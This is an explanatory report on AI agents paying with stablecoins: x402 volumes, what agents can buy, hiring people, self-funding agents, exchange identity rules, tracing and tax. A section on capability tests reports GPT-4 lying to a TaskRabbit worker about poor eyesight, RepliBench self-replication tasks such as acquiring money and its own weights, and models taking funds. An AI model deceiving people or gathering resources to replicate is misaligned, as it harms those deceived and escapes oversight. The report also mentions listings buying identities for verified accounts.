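Jin and colleagues also counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each on average. They describe this as an active market with five times as many sellers as buyers. Judging by Bitquery's figures, many of those sellers are probably experiments that their owners abandoned after receiving a payment or two.

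To see what registered agents do with their money, the researchers sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that offer tools to other software. Since January, 445 of these wallets had sent a total of 87,359 transactions. About 15% were trades on decentralized exchanges, and another 23% were plain transfers of tokens or of a blockchain's own currency. Just over half were transactions the researchers couldn't classify.

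Developers of this software worry more about security than about payments. Jin and colleagues used AI models to sort problem reports from public projects. Of the 377 reports that fit one of their categories, 118 (31.3%) described missing security controls, the most common problem. One tool let an agent run any command on its computer, and another wrote access credentials into its logs. The reports describe missing safeguards, not successful attacks, but an intruder who can run commands on an agent's computer can probably find a private key stored there.

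### Why the totals differ

Published totals for x402 range from under $1 million to $2.6 billion.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
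| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum and Optimism | 18.3 million | $2,590 million |

The periods and blockchains explain part of this, but the definition of an x402 payment matters more. Nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402, and the USDC contract records the use of an EIP-3009 authorization the same way whether a program is buying data or a person is moving savings.

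Bitquery counted every such authorization. Nearly nine-tenths of the value came from people using one contract on Arbitrum to move USDC to other blockchains, which has nothing to do with agents. Ling and colleagues counted an authorization only if it came from a known facilitator. Without that condition, they would have found just 3% more payments on Base, but the total value would have risen from $44.1 million to $772.1 million, because a few large transfers can outweigh millions of tiny ones.

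Visa's total excludes payments that Artemis identified as tests or as traders paying themselves. Vaughn (2026), in *Visa/Artemis*, calculates an average of $0.14 per payment from these figures. Visa's summary gives the average as a fraction of a cent, but its totals don't support that.

Some published numbers may be out of date. Alexandra, a writer for the trade site Stablecoin Insider, cites x402.org's own figures of 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million in the 30 days to August 24, 2026. That is more than six times the number of payments Jin and colleagues counted on Base shortly before, and closer to the 64.3 million Ling and colleagues counted for November 2025.

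Purchases will probably get harder to count. If a seller combines 5,000 purchases into one transaction, the blockchain shows one payment, so a fall in x402 payments could mean less activity or more batching. Dune records only the part of MPP that settles on a blockchain, so it misses card payments and the individual purchases within a session.

### What programs buy by the call

Agents mostly buy things they need for their own work. According to Grigera Naón, they buy computing power, live data from the web and tools for working with code. An agent can also pay for a more capable AI model to help with a difficult step, or for an automated tool to check a program for security flaws.

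Some sellers are established companies. CoinGecko, which publishes cryptocurrency prices, sells individual price lookups through x402, though it still calls the service experimental. Dune charged $0.05 per credit for queries when MPP launched. According to MPP, its services typically charge $0.01 to $0.10 per request.

The mix of merchants has changed several times. Hodge sorted the merchants on Base that TRM Labs could identify and found that speculation dominated in late 2025, much of it apparently from people creating joke tokens. There was also a burst of payments to one AI analysis service during that period. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. AI services returned in the middle of the year, mainly through one company's router, which passes agents' payments on to other sellers. No broad group of merchants has kept a steady share.

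### Who can refuse a purchase

Four parties can stop the 10-cent purchase, and in an ordinary x402 payment none of them has to know who owns the program.

| Who refuses | How | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| The facilitator | Declines to approve or submit the payment | Find a seller that uses another facilitator |
| Circle | Blocks the program's address in the USDC contract | Pay from another address, if it has money elsewhere |
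| Coinbase, as Base's operator | Leaves the payment out of Base's blocks | Pay on another blockchain, if the seller accepts it |
| The seller | Doesn't serve the request | Buy from someone else |

Facilitators are the most likely to refuse a payment. Coinbase's facilitator rejects payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and Circle's facilitator screens both the buyer and the seller. Anyone can run a facilitator, but the seller chooses which one to use, if any. A program whose x402 payment is refused therefore has to either persuade the seller to change that choice or buy from someone else, whereas a program sending an ordinary transaction can switch providers itself.

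There may be few alternative facilitators. Ling and colleagues found that the largest one handled 63.5% of x402 payments on Base. In August 2026, Bitquery traced nine in ten x402 payments on Base to 20 wallets funded from the same source, which suggests a single operator, though Bitquery couldn't identify it. CryptoSlate warns that the companies running facilitators will face political pressure, and this much concentration would make them easier to pressure.

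Switching to a coin that Circle can't freeze won't help much either. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the value sent through x402 was in Circle's USDC, and nearly every merchant in the catalog asks for it.

If Coinbase left a payment out of Base's blocks, the 12-hour route through Ethereum would be too slow, because the sample authorization in x402's specification expires after 65 seconds. The program would do better to pay on another blockchain, and about 42% of the offers in Coinbase's catalog also accept payment on Solana.

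TFTC objects in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) that using USDC on Base puts two trusted parties in every payment. Coinbase runs Base as well as a large facilitator and the catalog where agents look for sellers. Its facilitator adds a service to the catalog after settling a payment for that service, so a seller that avoids Coinbase may be harder for agents to find.

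The seller can ignore a request, block the program's internet address or ask the buyer to sign in. It can also take the money and send nothing. Visa points out that chargeback rules assume a human buyer and one clear order, and that there is no established way to reverse a payment that has passed through several agents.

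## What cryptocurrency can buy outside its own markets

### How many sellers accept it

A web service that charges 10 cents a request doesn't need to know who is paying, but most other sellers do, and few of those accept cryptocurrency. In the Federal Reserve's survey of US households for 2024, 8% of adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, but only about 2% had used it to buy something or send money.

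El Salvador required businesses to accept bitcoin from September 2021, and the government gave $30 of it to each citizen who downloaded the official wallet. The economists Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households a few months later. About 20% of firms accepted bitcoin, and 11.4% had sold anything for it. 88% of the firms with bitcoin sales converted the money into dollars. El Salvador dropped the requirement in 2025.

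A late 2025 poll of US merchants for PayPal and a cryptocurrency trade group put acceptance much higher, at 39%. The Federal Reserve's figure is a better guide to how much people buy with cryptocurrency, because PayPal sells cryptocurrency checkout and a merchant can offer it without any customers using it.

Merchants that accept cryptocurrency often use a payment company that takes the coins and pays the merchant in ordinary money. FX News Group's *Coinbase powers stablecoin acceptance for Checkout.com’s network of enterprise merchants* describes one such service, where customers pay in USDC or USDT and merchants receive dollars. Stripe offers another. According to Stripe's *Stablecoin payments*, customers almost anywhere can make these payments, but only US businesses can accept them, apart from a private trial in the European Union, Hong Kong, Mexico and Switzerland. Stablecoin Insider's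 *How to accept stablecoin payments on Stripe* gives a limit of $10,000 per payment.

A converter can also refuse the payment. The internet company Cloudflare accepts USDC through Stripe, and Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* warns that a charge can fail if screening flags the customer's wallet.

### What each seller wants to know

The table starts with the purchases that require the least information about the buyer. The stablecoin totals for invoices and wages are McKinsey's figures for 2025.

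| Purchase | How the seller gets paid | Identity needed | Size of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on open marketplaces | In cryptocurrency | A wallet address | About $1 million a quarter on one marketplace, Akash, in early 2025 |
| Small servers and domain names | In cryptocurrency or through a converter | An email address, often a name | No reliable count |
| Gift cards | The reseller takes cryptocurrency | An email address for small orders | No reliable count |
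| Gig work | Mostly in ordinary money | An account with the website | Hundreds of listings on the largest site for AI agents |
| Shopping with a crypto card | In ordinary money | A verified cardholder | $5.2 billion on Visa's stablecoin-linked cards in 2025 |
| Supplier invoices | Either way | Usually the customer's name and address | $226 billion in stablecoins between businesses |
| Travel | A specialist agency takes cryptocurrency | Each traveler's name | About $100 million a year at the best-known agency |
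| Wages | Often through a converter | A registered employer and a named worker | $11 billion in stablecoins from businesses to people |
| Property | Usually in ordinary money | A legal owner | No reliable count |

### Servers and domain names

On Akash, a marketplace for computing, owners of spare servers compete for customers. A program describes the machine it needs and the most it will pay, picks one of the offers and puts money in escrow to pay the owner as the rental runs. The program doesn't need an account, though it may first have to swap its USDC for Akash's own token. Amazon's cloud business asks new customers for a payment card and a phone number. Akash is tiny compared with that business, which takes in over $100 billion a year.

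Many small hosting companies also accept cryptocurrency and ask only for an email address. Their servers are powerful enough to run a website or an agent's software, but not a large AI model, so an agent running on one has to buy access to a model separately.

Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and put a website online without anyone filling in a form, but it still needs a person to authorize it. As Cloudflare (2026) explains, the person first logs in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. They must also accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending with any one provider to $100 a month.

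Domain names are harder to buy anonymously. ICANN, the organization that oversees them, requires registrars to collect each owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number, and to verify either the email address or the phone number. Customers can avoid giving these details by using Njalla, a privacy service that registers the domain in its own name and lets them use it. Njalla takes cryptocurrency and needs only an email or chat address. But Njalla is the domain's legal owner, so a program that lost the domain in a dispute with Njalla would have little legal basis for getting it back.

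### Gift cards and crypto cards

Sites such as Bitrefill sell gift cards for cryptocurrency, which the buyer can spend at stores that don't accept cryptocurrency themselves. Small orders usually require only an email address. A program can therefore buy a $50 Amazon gift card fairly easily, but it may need an account with the store to spend the card, and it will need a delivery address for any physical goods.

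Some of these sites also sell prepaid Visa or Mastercard cards. A US bank doesn't have to identify the buyer of a prepaid card if nobody can add money to it later. Such a card is the closest a program can get to an anonymous payment card, but some sellers, including Microsoft's cloud service, refuse prepaid cards.

The bank that issues an ordinary crypto card checks the holder's identity, as it would for any other card. When the holder buys groceries, the company managing the card checks the wallet's balance and sets aside enough stablecoins to cover the purchase. According to Visa's *Stablecoin linked cards monetize money movement*, either the card company converts the stablecoins before it pays Visa, or a custodian converts them for Visa afterwards. In both cases, the store gets ordinary money and can't tell that the customer paid with stablecoins.

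People spent $5.2 billion with these cards in 2025, 319% more than in 2024 but only 0.04% of all spending on Visa's network. The number of card programs grew from over 130 to over 160 by early 2026, and spending in that quarter was up nearly 200% from a year earlier, according to Visa's *Financing stablecoin linked card programs*. If spending grew that fast all year, it would reach about $15 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.1% of Visa's total.

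Part of this growth is a recovery. *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* (Copic, 2026) covers all crypto cards on Visa's network, including those that spend bitcoin. In April 2022, monthly spending was about 11 times its January 2021 level. It fell to about 4 times that level after TerraUSD collapsed, and had climbed back only to about 9 times by the end of 2025. Europe and North America dominated at the peak, but Asia-Pacific now leads.

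Counts from blockchain data are lower. CryptoSlate's *Stablecoins were supposed to bypass credit cards* put spending on crypto cards at $600 million a month in spring 2026, or $7.2 billion a year, with about 90% of transactions on Visa. Such counts are uncertain because, as Dune explains, some cards record every purchase on a blockchain, while others record only deposits onto the card or one combined payment for many purchases.

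People seem to use the cards for everyday shopping. COIN360 reports that groceries made up about 26% of January transactions on the European card offered by the exchange OKX. An AI agent can also shop with such a card if the cardholder allows it, but the issuer, the card network or the store can refuse a purchase.

### Invoices, wages, travel and property

Business invoices are the largest use of stablecoins in the table, and the supplier usually knows who is paying. In the EU, an invoice to a business normally has to show the customer's full name and address, though a simpler invoice is enough for sums up to €100. Suppliers also want to know whom to contact if a payment is late. That isn't a concern if a program pays in full before delivery, so a small supplier might well agree to sell to it.

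Paying a freelancer directly in USDC is also simple if the freelancer agrees. An employer, however, has to register with the tax authorities, and US federal rules require it to pay at least the minimum wage in money, not tokens. Payroll companies such as Deel let workers withdraw their pay in cryptocurrency, but the employer pays Deel in ordinary money. Even in the cryptocurrency industry, only 9.6% of workers received any pay in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to a survey by the investment company Pantera.

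The travel agency Travala sells flights and hotel rooms for cryptocurrency and reported about $100 million in revenue for 2024. Airlines still require each passenger's name, and also their date of birth for flights to, from or within the United States. A program can buy a ticket for a person if it supplies these details.

In property sales, the buyer usually converts the cryptocurrency to ordinary money first, because the seller's mortgage lender and the tax office expect to be paid in it. Even if everyone accepted USDC, the land registry would still record a person or company, not the software, as the new owner.

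### Hiring people for physical tasks

Alexander Liteplo, an engineer, launched RentAHuman in February 2026. On the website, AI agents hire people for tasks such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. The agent posts a task and a price, people apply, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the agent approves proof that the work is done. Agents can connect through the site's programming interface instead of its web pages.

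The site had more than 787,000 profiles in early December, but profiles are a poor measure of work. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed over 70,000 sign-ups in its first weeks, when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office had drawn 30 applicants but was still not done.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 public listings on February 20. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers at a median price of $25 per worker. Of the listings, 99 came through software connections, although a person can use those too. Some of these 99 were posted only seconds apart, and a few gave an address on the poster's own computer for workers' results, which strongly suggests automation.

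Mehta and Deshkumar's figures are inconsistent, but they imply that only between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places had been filled. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had never filled any. One of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but never got a reply or any money. A requester can get free work this way if applicants do the task in order to apply.

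By May 31 the site had grown to 779 listings for real tasks, but 404 of them had been cancelled (YeckehZaare, 2026, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*). The site labeled 71 of its listings as coming from an agent or bot, under only 19 names. That label may miss many agents, since in February almost every listing posted through software was labeled "human". Of two rival sites, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none.

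Neither study had access to payment data, and RentAHuman doesn't publish the number of paid jobs. In *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in the company, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. This is the site's income, and "recurring" suggests subscriptions, so the figure is weak evidence of what workers earned.

A WIRED journalist offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic as advertising for an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in a day when he hesitated. Some weeks after the launch, Futurism found a few apparently successful jobs, most of which involved holding a sign in public. Later uses may be more practical, as the company says its workers have recorded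 household chores to train robots and helped at a laundromat managed by an AI.

Few of these jobs show that a program can hire someone with cryptocurrency and no sponsor. Only 13 of the 303 listings in February were priced in cryptocurrency, and the rest in dollars or euros. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the site. At OpenTrain, another hiring service, *Credits and billing* instructs the agent to give its human a payment link, and the human pays by card and confirms the hire.

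The worker often has to reveal more than the employer. In May, 30.9% of the listings asked for something that identified the worker, and nearly half required the worker to do something in the physical world. Some listings in February were attempts to buy identities. Five offered a few dollars to people who would register with cryptocurrency and financial platforms and pass the identity checks, and another offered $150 for each verified financial account. Buying an account this way is fraudulent, and it is also risky for a program because the worker whose name is on the account can close it or take the money.

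### Agents meant to earn their own keep

In early 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, software for an AI agent that has to pay for the computer it runs on. According to the project's description, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest (2026) describes how such an agent can use stablecoins to rent computing, buy domains and pay for its own use of an AI model, without a person approving each step. Wen also owns servers for Conway Cloud, which rents computing to these agents. An agent that relies on Conway Cloud can do without a bank, but the service can still refuse to rent to it.

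There is little evidence that these agents can support themselves. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* reports that an agent called Fortune Cat had paid for its server on Conway Cloud in USDC for more than 230 hours. That is about ten days, and the agent's starting money alone could have covered it.

A Japanese project reportedly gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, Sami, was still running five months later. It had looked for paid software fixes, bid for jobs on marketplaces for agents and written books to sell. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relies on a single X thread and gives no income figures. Sami may have lasted by spending little rather than by earning money, since $600 covers five months at $120 a month.

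The agent's diary, published under the name sami, shows how easily it could have failed. At first its software activated it every five minutes to look for work, which used 85% of its budget before it had done anything. It later received software that monitored its wallet balance and other conditions while it was inactive. So people supplied the starting money and at least some of the tools, even if they let the agent choose its work.

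The AI company Anthropic published better accounts of a shop that its model Claude ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800 in roughly a month, partly because Anthropic staff talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes at a loss. A second version with newer models and better tools mostly made money by the end of the year. The shop used ordinary money, and Anthropic was its landlord and main source of customers.

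Some agents have received far more money from gifts and speculation than from work. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 of bitcoin to Andy Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. Strangers later sent the chatbot's wallet, which Ayrey controlled, large amounts of a joke token the chatbot had promoted, and the wallet's holdings passed $1 million in value.

### Tests of whether models can get money and computing

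Researchers have also tested whether AI models could gather resources without permission. In early 2023, the group now called METR asked GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. The model wrote to a worker on the gig site TaskRabbit, and a researcher operated the website for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

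The UK AI Security Institute built a much broader test, RepliBench, in 2025. Its 65 tasks fall into 20 groups and cover what a model would need to do to copy itself: obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own files, and keep the copies running. The tasks are simplified and mostly simulated. For example, a model might have to rent a server from an imitation cloud company. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest version of each group, its success rate was above 50% in only 9. It was good at renting servers but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long.

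In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do better. But passing the tasks separately is easier than completing them in sequence on the real internet, where a bank or hosting company may notice.

Earning money honestly is a separate skill. United Nations University describes a test of AI agents on 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, such as architectural drawings, video production and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and paid $632.60. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That figure, too, is probably out of date. An agent that could do the work would still need a way to sell it, and Upwork verifies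 its freelancers' identities.

The evidence that models can take money is stronger than the evidence that they can earn it. The clearest examples of taking are Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attacks on smart contracts and the OpenAI model that took a stranger's test ether.

### What $1,000 of USDC can buy

Suppose a program has $1,000 of USDC, a little ether for gas and no human sponsor. The prices in this table are rough figures for late 2026, except the price of the small job, which is the median from February's listings.

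| Purchase | Price | What the program must provide |
|---|---|---|
| A small server | $10 a month | An email address |
| An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 | $2.50 an hour | A wallet address |
| Data or the use of an AI model, through x402 | $0.01 to $0.10 a request | A wallet address |
| A domain name through a privacy service | $15 a year | An email address |
| A store gift card | Its face value, sometimes plus a small fee | An email address |
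| A small job done by a person | $25 | An account on a hiring site, and a willing worker |

The email address is a small obstacle. Large email services often want a phone number, but some smaller ones don't.

Running an AI model is likely to be the program's biggest expense. If it rented an H100 to run a model around the clock, the $1,000 would last 400 hours, or just under 17 days. The money would last much longer if the program rented the small server and paid for a model only when it needed one. Suppose the model costs 2 cents each time the program wakes up and checks for work.

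| How often it wakes | Model cost for 30 days | Total with the server | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | $172.80 | $182.80 | About 5 months |
| Every hour | $14.40 | $24.40 | About 3 years and 5 months |

These figures leave out the cost of doing any work. To run indefinitely on the hourly schedule, the program would have to earn a little over $24 a month after expenses. The median seller using x402 on Base took in $2.50 in August, which wouldn't cover the server.

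Some transactions are closed to a program, however much money it has, because it isn't a legal person. No bank will open an account or issue a reloadable card in its name, and no insurer will sell it a policy. It can't become an employer or sign a lease that a court would enforce against it. It could pay someone to buy a house on its behalf, but the house would belong to that person.

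## Where identity checks return: exchanges, on-ramps and the law

### Turning $10,000 of USDC into a bank transfer

Suppose a program has earned 10,000 USDC and owes $10,000 to a supplier that accepts only bank transfers. The program can't redeem the coins with Circle or open a bank account. It needs a sponsor, a person or company willing to put its name on the transaction, and the usual route is through an exchange.

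The sponsor first opens an account at the exchange. A person gives the same details a bank would ask for, then usually photographs an identity document and their own face. A company submits its registration papers and names its main owners, typically anyone with a stake of at least 25%. The program then sends its USDC to a deposit address the exchange has assigned to the sponsor. The exchange checks the coins' past transactions, exchanges them for dollars and sends the dollars to the sponsor's bank, which wires them to the supplier.

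| Step | Whose identity matters | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the exchange account | The sponsor | Identity documents, a company's owners, sanctions lists |
| Depositing the USDC | The sponsor, as owner of the program's address | The coins' history and, in the EU, who controls the address |
| Withdrawing the dollars | The sponsor, as holder of the bank account | Whether the names on the two accounts match |
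| Wiring the money | The sponsor and the supplier | Sanctions lists, unusual payments |

The exchange or either bank can refuse. If the exchange asks how the sponsor came by $10,000, the sponsor will need invoices or the program's records to answer.

Software can do most of this once the accounts exist. Many exchanges issue access keys that let a program sell coins and withdraw dollars to a bank account the customer has already approved. A person is therefore needed at the start but doesn't have to approve each payment. Some payment companies let customers skip some steps by taking stablecoins and paying the supplier directly, but they verify their customers too.

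### What the rules require

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standards and extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. The standards bind companies only once a country turns them into law, but a country that falls too far behind can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it.

The best-known standard is the travel rule. As FATF (2026) explains, a company that transfers cryptocurrency for a customer must obtain, keep and pass on information about the sender and the recipient. When one program pays another from a self-custody wallet, no company handles the transfer, so nobody has to collect this information.

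In the United States, exchanges have counted as money services businesses since 2013. They must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's money-laundering unit, run a program to prevent laundering, and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more and cash transactions above $10,000. The US travel rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. Most states also require a license. Someone who only sells or spends their own coins doesn't have these duties, so the sponsor doesn't have to register. In 2023 the exchange Binance pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business, among other charges, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

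The EU's main cryptocurrency law, MiCA, requires exchanges to have a license. It covers people, companies and "certain other undertakings" (Transparency International EU, *European Union's legislative framework on virtual assets*, 2026), so it has no category for software acting alone.

A separate European Union regulation covers transfers of any amount. It requires the sender's name and blockchain address, plus either a postal address and document numbers or a date and place of birth. Of these, a program has only a blockchain address. When coins arrive from a self-custody wallet, the exchange must get the same information from its customer. For transfers above €1,000, it must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet.

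Exchanges usually test whether a customer controls an address by asking for a small payment from it or a message signed with its key. The program in the example could do either at its sponsor's request. The test would then show that the sponsor can have the key used, but not that the sponsor decides what the program does with it. If information is missing, the exchange can reject the transfer, return the coins or ask for the missing details before crediting the account.

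| Rule | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International travel rule | $1,000 or €1,000 for the full requirements | Applies where countries have adopted it |
| US travel rule | $3,000 | In force |
| US reports of suspicious transactions at exchanges | $2,000 | In force |
| US reports of cash transactions | Above $10,000 | In force |
| EU sender and recipient data | None | In force since December 30, 2024 |
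| EU check on control of a self-custody address | Above €1,000 | In force since December 30, 2024 |
| EU license for exchanges | None | Transition period for existing firms ended July 1, 2026 |
| EU ban on anonymous accounts | None | Adopted, applies from July 10, 2027 |

The ban in the last row comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which forbids banks and cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that hide transactions by using coins designed for anonymity. It applies to accounts at companies and not to self-custody, though people sometimes wrongly describe it as a ban on anonymous wallets. The regulation will also stop the banks that process card payments for European merchants from accepting anonymous prepaid cards issued outside the EU, unless regulators exempt cards with a proven low risk. This will make prepaid cards less useful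 to programs that buy them with cryptocurrency.

The same regulation gives customers some protection against automated refusals. A company may use AI to decide whether to accept or drop a customer, but a human has to be meaningfully involved, and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

Rules on self-custody could tighten later. The European Union's transfer regulation requires the European Commission to report by June 30, 2027 on how well the rules are working. In that report, the Commission must consider whether to limit, control or prohibit transfers involving self-custody addresses.

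### Cash machines and person-to-person trades

Crypto ATMs take banknotes and send cryptocurrency to an address the customer chooses. A minority also pay out cash. Their US operators are money services businesses with the same basic duties as exchanges. Many operators ask for only a phone number for small purchases and require an identity document above a limit they set themselves.

The machines wouldn't help the program much, because somebody would have to collect the notes and take them to a bank, which would identify the depositor. Fees often exceed 10%, so turning 10,000 USDC into cash could cost over $1,000.

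Governments worry mostly about fraud, because scammers send victims to cryptocurrency ATMs. Americans reported about $247 million in losses from these scams to the FBI in 2024. California limits each customer to $1,000 a day at the machines, and Australia introduced a A$5,000 limit on cash transactions in 2025. Britain's regulator had registered no operators by then, so every machine in the country was illegal.

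In person-to-person trading, a buyer and seller deal directly, often through a website that holds the coins until the seller confirms the money has arrived. Large sites such as Binance's check the identity of both people. Two people can also trade without a website, but anyone who does this regularly as a business in the United States has to register. In 2019 FinCEN fined a Californian, Eric Powers, $35,000 for failing to register. Powers had made more than 200 trades of over $10,000 each in cash.

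A private trade still involves banks when one side pays by bank transfer. The buyer's dollars move between two accounts, each in a different verified name.

Officials know little about the size of this market. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated direct transfers between self-custody wallets considered them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected figures on them. An earlier attempt to measure these transfers produced no definite number because the data companies disagreed too much.

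### How tracing connects an address to a name

Exchanges usually give each customer a separate deposit address. An investigator who sees the program's 10,000 USDC arrive at one can ask the exchange, normally with a legal order, whose account it is. The investigator can then connect the name from the exchange's identity check to years of earlier payments by working backward to whoever first sent the program ether for gas, the customers who paid it, and any other addresses it used.

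Tracing companies also group addresses that seem to have one owner. If a Bitcoin payment spends coins from five addresses, they usually assume that one person holds all five keys. This assumption is wrong when several people deliberately build a payment together. On Ethereum, a common clue is a shared source of funds, which Ling and colleagues also used to look for linked x402 wallets.

Exchange records can help identify someone years after a payment. Bitcoin Fog was a service that mixed users' bitcoin to hide its origin. Investigators traced the 2011 payment for the service's web domain to exchange accounts belonging to Roman Sterlingov. Police arrested him in 2021, and a jury convicted him in 2024. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

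That ruling gives no error rate for tracing software. Before the trial, a witness from Chainalysis, whose software the investigators used, had testified that she knew of no scientific evidence for the software's accuracy.

If an address holds 900 USDC of honest earnings, receives 100 stolen USDC and then sends 200 to an exchange, how much of that payment is "tainted" depends on a further choice about how to count the stolen money.

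| Method | Part of the 200 USDC treated as stolen |
|---|---|
| Everything from the address is tainted | 200 |
| Taint spreads in proportion | 20 |
| The first coins in are the first out | 0 |

Each method has defenders. The last follows a rule that English courts have applied to mixed bank accounts since 1816. Exchanges choose their own methods and limits, so one may accept a deposit that another puts on hold.

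An exchange can't stop coins from reaching its address, but it can decline to credit them to the customer's account. It may hold them, ask questions, return them or report the customer to the authorities. US law bars the exchange from telling the customer about the report, so the sponsor may see only a notice that the deposit is under review.

A program that sells to strangers is likely to be paid from a suspect address sooner or later. In November 2026 Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi for the $6.5 billion it was seeking after the October theft, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The order is against unidentified people and lists 26,000 addresses, and Binance can add more as it traces the money. If one of those addresses had paid the program 10 cents for data, the exchange might well ignore it, but a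 payment of $5,000 would be harder to explain.

### What tax offices will see

The sponsor will owe tax on the $10,000, since a program can't be a taxpayer. Under US rules, USDC received for work is income when it arrives, even if nobody converts it.

US exchanges have had to report customers' sales to the tax authority since the 2025 tax year. For stablecoins, they can use a simpler method and report nothing if a customer's sales total $10,000 or less in a year. The sale in the example is at that limit, so the exchange might not report it, though the tax is still due. Another rule would have required some DeFi websites to report too, but Congress repealed it in April 2025, before it took effect.

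Other countries are adopting the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, a standard from the OECD, an economic organization of rich countries. Under it, exchanges and similar companies report each customer's transactions to their own tax office, which passes the data to the country where the customer lives. Dozens of countries will start sharing this data in 2027, many of them using records that companies began collecting in January 2026. The United States has planned to start in 2029.

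Chainalysis counted gains, income and payments on six blockchains in 2025 and estimated that the framework would cover 14% of the total, or about $64 billion (The Block, *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025*, 2026). The other 86% came from decentralized exchanges, direct transfers, payments, and income earned on a blockchain, which is the kind of activity a program would have.

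The $457 billion leaves out trading inside centralized exchanges. The framework mainly covers that trading, so it must cover more than 14% of all taxable activity. Chainalysis sells software to tax offices, so it benefits if they think they are missing a lot of taxable activity.

The framework does help tax offices start looking for the rest, because exchanges must report the total each customer moves to outside wallets. If someone withdraws $200,000 to self-custody and declares nothing for three years, an official has a reason to ask about the money.

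### How much gets through

The theft from Bybit in February 2025 is a hard test of these controls because the whole industry watched the stolen money from the first day. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals.

| Share of the stolen funds | March 20, 2025 | April 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Still traceable | 88.9% | 68.6% |
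| Lost to view | 7.6% | 27.6% |

After two months, companies had frozen about $54 million of the roughly $1.4 billion, and investigators had lost track of about $386 million. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks* repeats an official statement from June 2025 that 3.8% had been "recovered". That number matches Zhou's figure for frozen funds, so the amount returned may have been smaller. Investigators could see where the coins in the middle row were, but nobody could seize them until they reached a company willing to act.

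The Binance theft initially went differently from the Bybit theft, with Tether and Circle freezing about 37% of the money. Much of the difference is probably because the Bybit thieves took mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Binance told CBS News for *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* that it was also working with police, issuers and tracing companies to recover more.

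Large licensed exchanges let criminal money through as well. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined an address at Binance that the US Treasury had linked to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. The address had received more than $700,000, nearly all from accounts at Coinbase. Both companies check their customers' identities, which left records for investigators but didn't stop the transfers.

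In FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of the countries that answered the question (91 of 109) had passed a travel rule law, up from 73% a year before. Those 91 make up 44% of FATF's full network of 205 members. Another 58 members didn't return the survey, and others weren't asked because they ban cryptocurrency businesses or haven't decided what to do about them. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any action against a company over the rule.

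Countries supplied those answers themselves. Outside reviewers, who had assessed 149 countries by April 2026, found that only 43 (29%) met or mostly met the requirement for preventive measures at cryptocurrency businesses, which includes the travel rule. Some of these assessments are older than the countries' current laws, so the true position is somewhere between the countries' answers and the reviewers' findings.

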